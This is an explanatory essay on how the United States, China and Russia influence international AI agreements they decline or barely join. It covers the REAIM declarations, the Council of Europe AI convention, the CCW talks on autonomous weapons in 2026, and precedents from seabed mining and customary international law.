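# How great powers outside international AI agreements still shape what those agreements mean

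## What it means to be outside an AI agreement

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are treaties, declarations and resolutions in which governments set out how states, armies and companies should build and use the technology. Most date from 2023 or later, and few have legal force. Three great powers (the United States, China and Russia) often refuse these agreements, accept only the mildest ones, or join the talks but oppose anything stronger. They can still influence what the agreements say and how other states apply them.

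On 4 and 5 February 2026, delegations from 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2023. The summit produced a declaration called "Pathways to Action", on matters such as testing, training and chains of command. Thirty-five states signed it at the close, but the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Both had sent delegations, though Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes them as substantially smaller than those at the previous summit in Seoul. Russia did not attend.

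China declined to join the declaration, but the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control, a principle close to some of the document's contents. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives the foreign ministry's account of the speech. Judging the effect of such a refusal depends on knowing what the document would have required, how far outside it the state really is, and what it would take to change the document's meaning.

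### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. Joining usually takes two steps: a government signs the text and later ratifies it, giving the formal consent that makes the state a party once the treaty is in force. A state can therefore sign and even ratify a treaty some time before it binds anyone. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* calls it the first binding treaty specifically on AI governance. The United States was among the first signatories, as Irish Tech News reported at the time. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU ratified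 it on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no date of entry into force beside that ratification.

Political declarations lack this machinery. A government endorses one by announcing its support, which creates no legal duty. How much an endorser has promised depends a good deal on the verbs. Human Rights Watch, writing about declarations on armed conflict, notes that states may commit to "end" a problem, to "spare no effort to end" it, or only to "promote" solutions. The declarations on military AI tend to use softer wording. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and in the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the endorsing states "believe" that certain measures should be implemented. In the A Coruña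 text, from REAIM (2026), the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take steps that include sharing information about national policies "where consistent with national security".

A declaration without legal force can restate legally binding duties. The A Coruña endorsers invite states to uphold international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and to review the legality of new weapons in line with their existing obligations. A state that refuses to endorse the declaration keeps whatever duties of this kind it already had. It avoids only the added political expectations, such as naming a senior official for responsible military AI or keeping audit trails for its systems.

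In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote and none has a veto. On subjects like AI, the Assembly's resolutions recommend conduct to states, but they can also instruct UN officials and set up meetings. The 2024 resolution on military AI requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the 2025 resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) recounts. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Its vote recorded its objections but did not stop the meeting. States don't join a resolution as they join a treaty, so a state's standing consists of its vote, its explanation of that vote, and its later conduct.

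Companies also make commitments at summits, but these do not bind states. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. One was the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government did not endorse the summit's statements. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a voluntary code of conduct for model developers. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs to support the code. A government may therefore stay outside an agreement while firms under its jurisdiction make promises on the same subject, and it can still pass laws that make those promises easier or harder to keep. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues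 that states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas for non-binding AI commitments, negotiating them and carrying them out, even where companies and civil society take part.

### Degrees of standing

Between full membership and absence there are several positions, and a great power may occupy different ones in different forums at the same time.

A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. It then has a duty to the other parties to do what the treaty requires. A state that has signed but not ratified has a much smaller duty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. American officials still treat many of its provisions as customary international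 law, which is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law.

An endorser has publicly supported a non-binding text. An observer attends meetings of a body whose treaty it has not joined, and can often speak there but does not take part in decisions. In September 2025, for example, 42 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) made a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, supported the statement, which added political weight but no votes (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

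A state that blocks an agreement from inside the talks has more power than its reputation as an outsider suggests. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the CCW, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They must follow the CCW rules they have accepted, but they have no duty to accept new ones. The CCW consists of a general convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, and a new protocol would bind only the states that consent to it. The expert group on autonomous weapons also works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". Each of the three could therefore block a future rule while the group drafts it or decline to ratify the result, whereas a state with no seat in the talks could only decline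 to ratify.

Lastly, some states don't attend at all. Absence can be a protest or a sign of indifference, but sometimes the hosts haven't invited the state. TechSpot reported that Russia was not invited to the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, so it would be wrong to read its missing endorsement that year as a considered judgment on the text.

Two broader terms cover these positions. An outside state has neither joined nor endorsed the agreement under discussion. A lightly committed state has signed without ratifying, endorsed only a non-binding text, or joined a forum while opposing new rules there. The United States has taken all three of these lightly committed positions, depending on the agreement.

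### Where the three great powers stand

The three stood as follows in the summer of 2026. "Not endorsed" means only that the state's name is not on the list of supporters.

| Instrument | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW (treaty, in force since 1983) | Party | Party | Party |
| Council of Europe AI convention (treaty, 2024) | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not signed |
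| Bletchley Declaration (AI summit, 2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement (AI summit, May 2024) | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Paris statement (AI summit, 2025) | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| New Delhi Declaration (AI summit, 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed; not invited |
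| REAIM Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) | Endorsed | Attended, not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | Attended, not endorsed | Attended, not endorsed | Did not attend |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Launched and endorsed; follow-up work stopped in 2025 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI (created 2025) | Let the founding resolution pass; rejects global governance of AI | Let the founding resolution pass; supports a global framework | Let the founding resolution pass |

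Host governments' lists settle the REAIM entries for 2023 and 2026. The list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China and the United States but not Russia. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45 states by July and includes none of the three. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that the United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and China refused. China had nevertheless joined the ministerial talks there, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The evidence is thinner for Russia's New Delhi entry, which rests on a Chinese-language article, Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), that counts Russia among the 91 endorsers.

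None of the three is a party to a treaty devoted to AI. The only AI-specific declaration that all three have endorsed is New Delhi's, and Brookings points to its references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Their other endorsements differ. China endorsed the Paris statement and refused the texts of both 2024 Seoul summits, while the United States did the reverse. A formal act may reveal little about states' positions, as the table's row on the UN bodies shows. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue without a vote, yet CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that an American official at the UN rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI while China spoke in favor of a global framework.

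A government can also remain on an agreement's list of supporters after it stops acting on its endorsement. The United States launched the 2023 Political Declaration, held a plenary meeting and set up working groups with the other endorsers. According to Just Security, the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid shift in American policy on military AI between the two administrations, from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist approach. When a government no longer acts on its endorsement, other endorsers have to decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

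### What an agreement means

An agreement's meaning consists of its wording, the interpretation its members accept, and the conduct they treat as compliance. A state can influence one of these without affecting the others.

In the CCW talks, for example, the chair introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the draft text to describe the human role in using an autonomous weapon. Most states supported the phrase, but states disagreed about whether it described an existing legal requirement. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan thought international humanitarian law already requires such control and judgment, at least implicitly. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but denied that they were existing legal requirements. An army that used a weapon without this control would therefore be breaking the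 law on Austria's reading, but might still be acting lawfully on the American one.

Even if states settled that dispute, they would still have to agree on what an army must do. One state could require an operator to approve each target, another could limit the area and time in which a weapon may search for targets, and both could describe their practice as appropriate to the context. The A Coruña declaration also leaves states room to choose. Its endorsers invite one another to share national policies only where this is consistent with national security, so a government that judges every relevant document too sensitive could publish nothing and still say it had followed the text.

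Under the Vienna Convention, a reader interprets a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The reader also takes account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means, which gives the parties' practice formal weight. An outside state has no such standing, so to change the accepted interpretation it must usually persuade, pressure or supply the parties. A non-binding declaration has no comparable test for whose practice counts, so outsiders' readings can more easily gain acceptance alongside members' readings.

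Agreements exist alongside norms and regimes, which nobody signs. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. Li's remarks in A Coruña are some evidence that China accepts, at least in words, the norm that humans keep control of weapons, whether or not it signs an agreement. Words are weak evidence about conduct, and a government may support a norm in general terms because it expects to decide what those terms mean. A regime is the whole set of rules, forums and habits that govern one subject among states. The regime for military AI includes the CCW talks, the REAIM summits, the General Assembly's resolutions and the armed forces' own practices. Although the United States is outside the A Coruña declaration, it is still part of this regime and keeps its seat at the CCW talks in Geneva.

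### Weakening and steering

An outside state weakens an agreement when its absence reduces membership, lowers compliance among the remaining members, or leads negotiators to settle for a shallower text. These effects concern breadth, which is how many states and how much of the activity an agreement covers, and depth, which is how much it requires. Increasing one often reduces the other. Negotiators who want a reluctant power to join may drop the clauses it dislikes, but they may keep them if it leaves the talks early. An agreement should therefore be compared with the one that would have existed had the state taken part. Full membership is the wrong measure if negotiators achieved it by emptying the text. All three great powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, for example, but it contains little that could constrain them.

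An outside state steers an agreement when it helps cause the members to adopt its preferred reading. If they would have chosen that reading anyway, for their own reasons, the state has not steered the agreement. Steering does not always make an agreement milder. Suppose thirty states join a treaty on autonomous weapons and then review their own weapons using the testing manual of a large army whose government refused to sign. All thirty remain members and may comply scrupulously, and the manual may be stricter than anything the negotiators had in mind, but the outsider has still supplied the working definition of a properly tested weapon.

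Both effects can occur together. An outside power might press for a vague term during the talks, see the other states adopt it in the hope of winning its signature, and then decline to sign. The agreement would be shallower and lack a major military, and its members would be left with language that the absent state had chosen.

Something similar happened to the language on nuclear weapons in the REAIM texts, though the cause is uncertain. According to Just Security, China objected to the 2024 Blueprint mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 declaration has no such passage, which makes it shallower on that subject and closer to what China wanted, but China did not endorse it. RSIS attributes the omission to the nuclear-armed states as a group, which it says do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. France, Pakistan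 and the United Kingdom all have nuclear weapons and endorsed the 2026 text, so the pressure to leave the passage out may have come as much from states inside the agreement as from China.

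## How a great power changes a text it may never join

China objected to the nuclear passage in the 2024 REAIM text, the drafters of the 2026 text left it out, and China still did not endorse the new text. Treaty talks often follow the same order. A great power first states its objections in working papers, in meetings and privately to other governments. Delegations that want its signature can then delete the clause it opposes, turn a duty into a recommendation, exempt an activity such as national defence, or let each state choose how to comply. The power has to decide whether to join, delay or leave only after the delegates have fixed the wording and opened the text for signature.

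The timing of concessions favours a great power that objects to a draft. The other states make their concessions during drafting, whereas the power makes its own, if any, at ratification, perhaps years later. Its delegates may be sincere and still unable to promise that it will ratify. An American president, for example, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The other states also cannot easily take back a concession, because restoring a deleted clause means reopening the text with every government that has since accepted it.

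A great power can also recruit other objectors. In September 2026, as the expert group on autonomous weapons neared the end of its final session in Geneva, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States was working for a consensus. The diplomat may have been right, since a state that intends to wreck a text has less need of allies on its wording. Some objections also improve a text, because governments with large armed forces may know better than others which clauses an army could not carry out.

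### Depth against breadth

Whether a concession is worth making depends on how much depth the agreement loses and how much breadth it gains. The standard account of depth, given by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), measures it by how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that high compliance may be a sign of shallow agreements, because states mostly sign treaties that ask for small changes. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states comply with most treaties most of the time and concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they advised that a small group of willing states begin with a demanding agreement and admit others later, because reluctant founders would pull the terms down towards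 their own preferences.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, since no world government can force a state to stay in a treaty. In the model, such a treaty attracts many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than the states would achieve separately. When cooperation could achieve a lot, states are also strongly tempted to leave the work to others. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett showed that a treaty that requires little but includes every state can sometimes do more good than a demanding one with few members.

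Suppose one great power carries out half of some harmful activity and all other states together carry out the other half. A strict text would cut its members' activity by 80%, so if only the great power stays out, the total falls by 40%. A diluted text that everyone joins would cut the total by 30%. The strict text does better, even though it covers only half of the activity.

The outside power may expand when the others cut back, for instance by taking over their customers. If it replaces a quarter of what the others give up, it adds back 10 points, and the strict text also achieves a 30% cut. The power may also accept the dilution and still stay out, in which case the others cut 30% of their own half, which is only 15% of the total.

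| Fall in total activity | Power does not expand | Power expands by a quarter of others' cuts | Power expands by half of others' cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict text, power outside | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Diluted text, power joins | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Diluted text, power outside | 15% | 11.25% | 7.5% |

Negotiators have to choose between the texts before they know whether the power will join. If the power would expand by a quarter, the diluted text matches the strict one only if the power is certain to join, and otherwise does worse. If it would expand by half, the diluted text does better on average once the chance of its joining is above about 56%. At that chance, the diluted text's two possible results, 30% and 7.5%, have a weighted average of 20%, the same as the strict text's result. If the power carried out more than 62.5% of the activity, the strict text would achieve less than 30%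 without it, even if it did not expand at all.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that the whole trade-off arises from the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different levels for different members, a reluctant state can join without lowering what the willing ones do. In the example, the others could cut by 80% and the power by 30%, for a total fall of 55%. This objection is sound in theory, but in practice governments may refuse to cut far more than their largest competitor does, and they are likely to resist most when the activity is military.

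The example also assumes that members stay in while the outsider expands, which may be too optimistic for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used to train AI. A state outside the agreement that had been far behind then acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap. This gives the members a reason to withdraw, so one outsider's expansion could end the agreement. Finke suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, roughly the time it took to complete the fastest-built large data centre to date.

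### The law of the sea

The longest test of these ideas concerns seabed mining. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982 and tried to settle it by consensus, but at the end the United States asked for a vote. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and the United States voted against.

The United States objected mainly to Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which set the rules for minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and gave it a mining arm, the Enterprise. The rules limited production, required mining companies to sell technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and allowed later amendments to bind states that had not agreed to them. They also did not guarantee the United States a seat on the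 Authority's Council. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign. Britain and West Germany, which shared many of these objections, did not sign either.

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and they risked having an Authority with no funding from the main industrial states and few companies to license. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal consultations on the American and other objections since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, released states from the duty to finance the Enterprise, and removed the amendment procedure that the United States disliked. It gave groups of states on the Council the power to block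 decisions. It also reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention came into force, which was the United States.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement the day after its adoption, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998 and has been an observer since, though the agreement still reserves a seat for it.

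With the concession, the developing countries accepted a weaker convention but gained many more members. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States, whose objections were the best known, has not joined. The other industrial states had their own reasons for wanting the changes, so the United States was not solely responsible for them. The reserved seat is the clearest American contribution, since no other government had any use for it.

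The concession also gave the parties no control over the United States, which had helped to loosen the mining rules as an outsider and later began to license mining under its own rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction, under a 1980 American law. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In July the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether the Authority's contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the American ocean agency completed a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single process.

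### The Council of Europe convention

The United States was only an observer in the Council of Europe's talks on AI, but it had influence because other delegations wanted the country with the largest AI companies to join. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that Washington had secured a drafting group open only to prospective parties. As a result, civil society organisations could attend the full committee but could not watch the drafting.

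The main American demand was that the convention cover public authorities by default and leave each state to decide about private companies. The European Commission wanted companies included. In the final text, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". This resembles Gilligan's solution because a willing state can accept the full duties without forcing them on a reluctant one. But it also makes the lighter option available to every party, including states that might have accepted the stricter rule if it had been the only option.

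The convention's treatment of national security is harder to trace to American influence. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention entirely. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute had already excluded national defence from the organisation's remit, so that exclusion would probably have appeared whatever the United States wanted. The EU had also written a national security exclusion into its AI Act. Because American and European governments wanted much the same thing, American support for these terms is weak evidence that the United States steered the outcome.

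The United States has still not ratified. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The American signature makes the concession look only slightly better than the case in the bottom row of the table. Unless the United States ratifies, the convention does not require it to address the risks from its own companies, and the other parties keep the more flexible clause.

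### What consensus adds

In the seabed and Council of Europe talks, a reluctant power could threaten to stay out of the agreement. A consensus rule gives it more leverage, since any participating state can threaten to block the whole text. A state seldom needs to object formally, because drafters remove in advance whatever they expect it to reject.

The expert group on autonomous weapons also treated its working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as a single package, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore withhold agreement to a paragraph it liked in order to change another. Consensus is also required on procedure, including the choice of a chair. At the 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the CCW, the president explained that the nomination had depended on a shortened format. Reaching Critical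 Will's *CCW Report* records that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

If a forum decides by vote, a majority can adopt a text over a great power's objection, as the law of the sea conference did in 1982. The losing state can still refuse to join, withhold its money, and keep its weapons outside the treaty's limits. Like-minded states can also leave a forum where one state can block agreement and write their own treaty, as the sponsors of the 1997 landmine ban did. This avoids the veto, but the new treaty will not initially bind the objector.

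### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had until the end of 2026 to produce its elements of an instrument, though the parties had hoped for them by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes and deletions by the United States and Russia. The report covers, among other things, human responsibility for the use of these weapons and limits on where and for how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that the group had confirmed general principles of existing law without agreeing on prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was dropped from the final report. The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, then had to decide what the group should do with these elements.

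Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a year of negotiations on a new protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A week later, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States and Russia against.

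In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument as an alternative, which states could adopt sooner and revise as technology changed. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the paper's claim that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the risks to civilians. The United States also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it. This argument for wide participation over stronger commitments has some force, though the United States could remove much of the problem by ratifying. Russia preferred open-ended discussions to any negotiations.

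The proposals and the outcome compare as follows, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the adopted document.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 a year |
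| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled at once when Russia objected to the EU's right to speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had anticipated the dispute the day before. The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they met informally all week. In Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, pointed out that meeting informally left them unable to review the convention itself.

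Schialer's draft nevertheless had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. The most detailed account of what happened to it is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which drafters use to mark disputed words. The brackets included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. That night the majority gave up the word "framework", then "protocol", and then even the presumption that the result would be a protocol.

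Under the text as it stood at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the group was still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, neither was in the text. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of its account rely on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), likewise reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. There is less evidence of what American delegates did in those last hours.

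The group's final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" specifying how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group first meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It works by consensus throughout, so it can recommend a protocol only with Russian and American consent. Adopting the protocol would also require their consent.

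The group already had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" under its 2021 mandate, reproduced by GGE on LAWS (2022). In 2023 its task became to elaborate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 an instrument. Each change moved the task closer to a finished text, but no mandate has settled whether that text will be binding.

Judgements of the result differ mainly in what they compare it with. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could be seen as falling short. The new mandate is an advance on the previous one. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", which it was compared with the draft that most states had supported on Tuesday. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the number of states in favour of negotiations was a strong signal.

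Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is truer of Russia, because the United States had asked for five years and a guarantee that the instrument would not be binding, but got two years and no decision on whether it would bind. Both governments still kept their veto over that decision, and neither had to promise anything in return for the wording the majority gave up. Even if the group recommends a protocol in 2028 and the parties adopt it, the United States and Russia could decline to ratify it, which would leave the other states with a text softened for two powers that had stayed outside it.

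Some supporters of a treaty now want to leave the CCW. Rauf expects them to wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 sessions before launching a separate process like the one that banned cluster munitions in 2008. Japan's government made the opposite case in 2024, arguing that rules in this field work only if the states with advanced technology take part. That argument is strong if outside powers would greatly expand their use of autonomous weapons while others held back. If they would build much the same weapons either way, the majority loses little by writing a stricter text without them. The invented example also depended on the size of this expansion, and nobody has a good estimate of it for autonomous weapons.

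## How outside states affect customary international law

Suppose most states give up on consensus after 2028 and conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia. The treaty would not bind either power, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Signing without ratifying would add only the limited duty in Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory can end that duty, as the United States did in 2002 when it wrote to the UN that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed sixteen months earlier.

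The two powers' later conduct would not count in interpreting the treaty either, because Article 31(3)(b) covers only practice that establishes the parties' own agreement. An outside state therefore has legal influence mainly through customary international law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may bind outside states as custom. Custom can also affect how the parties read their own treaty, because Article 31(3)(c) requires an interpreter to take account of other legal rules that apply between them. For example, an outside power that helped shape a customary rule on testing new weapons could influence what the treaty required of the parties' own tests.

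### How a treaty rule becomes custom

A customary rule requires both general practice and acceptance as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice includes what armies do and what governments write in statutes, military manuals and diplomatic notes. Acceptance as law means states follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. Governments nearly always receive foreign leaders with certain ceremonies, for instance, but no customary rule requires this because they do it out of courtesy.

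A great power can start a custom without a treaty. In 1945 the United States, under President Truman, claimed the oil and other resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast. Other coastal states made similar claims, and in 1958 states wrote the new right into a convention. The rules for dividing a shelf between neighbours were less settled, and a dispute over them produced the leading case on how treaty rules become custom.

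Article 6 of the 1958 convention set the boundary between neighbours at an equal distance from both coasts, unless they agreed otherwise or special circumstances justified another line. West Germany's North Sea coast curves inward, so equidistant lines would have left it with a small share of the shelf. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule bound it anyway, as custom. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the argument in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Governments still rely on the judgment. Pakistan attached the judgment's main paragraphs on custom to the *Rejoinder of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2018), filed in a case that India had brought against it.

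The court doubted that Article 6 was the kind of rule that could become general law. States had to try to reach agreement before applying it, they disagreed about what "special circumstances" meant, and they could join the convention while opting out of the article. The court accepted that very widespread and representative membership might be enough to create a customary rule quickly, provided it included "States whose interests were specially affected". But the 1958 convention had only 39 parties. Seven of these were landlocked, while about 104 states had a coast at the time (Heller 2018, *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*).

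Denmark and the Netherlands also cited some fifteen boundaries that states had drawn by equidistance. More than half of those states were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they had presumably been applying the treaty, and their conduct was not evidence of custom. The others might have chosen equidistance because it was convenient, and the International Court of Justice found "not a shred of evidence" that they had felt legally obliged to use it. The court said that the short time since 1958 did not by itself prevent a customary rule from forming, but that practice over a short period, including that of specially affected states, would have to be "extensive and virtually uniform".

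The judgment makes outsiders' conduct unusually valuable as evidence. If 150 states join a treaty and follow it, their compliance shows mainly that they keep their treaties. To find out whether the rule also exists as custom, a court has to look at how states outside the treaty behave, and why. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described this as a paradox in 1970, since each new party leaves fewer states whose conduct could show a custom outside the treaty. The court did allow that near-universal membership might be enough to establish a custom, but a treaty without three great powers would be unlikely to meet that test.

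A treaty can influence custom even before it enters into force. In a 1985 dispute between Libya and Malta, the International Court of Justice held that it had to consider which parts of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already bound the two states as custom, because an overwhelming majority of states had adopted the text. In 1983, President Reagan had already announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation, while continuing to reject its rules on seabed mining. Developing countries objected that the convention was a package and that states could not pick the parts they liked. The United States has never joined the convention, but it has relied on the navigation rules as custom ever since.

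### Stopping a rule and escaping it

A great power that dislikes an emerging rule can try to stop it from becoming custom. If the states that the rule specially affects do not follow it, the practice may be too narrow to support a general rule. The rule then binds no state as custom, including those that wanted it, although they can still bind themselves by treaty.

Persistent objection has a narrower effect, exempting only a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. The rule still binds everyone else. In a 1951 case between Britain and Norway, the International Court of Justice found that a ten-mile limit on the lines states draw across bays would not have applied to Norway even if it had been a general rule, because Norway had always opposed its use on the Norwegian coast. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018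 that an objector must state its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. Most lawyers also think that objecting cannot exempt a state from the few rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on torture.

Both doctrines may apply to the same dispute. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids reprisals against civilians, which are otherwise unlawful attacks intended to force an enemy to obey the law. The United States never joined the treaty and has long maintained that it may carry out such reprisals in extreme cases. Britain joined but reserved the right to use them as a last resort. Stanislau Lashkevich argues in *Beyond Headcounts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that this dissent among experienced militaries leaves it disputed whether the ban is general custom. If the ban did become custom, the United States would probably be exempt as a persistent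 objector, but Britain could not claim the same exemption because it is a party to the treaty.

A great power has good reason to prefer the first result. An exemption for itself alone would leave its allies bound, and they might refuse to take part in operations that their own law forbade. The great power would also have to keep defending its exemption from a rule that other governments treated as settled.

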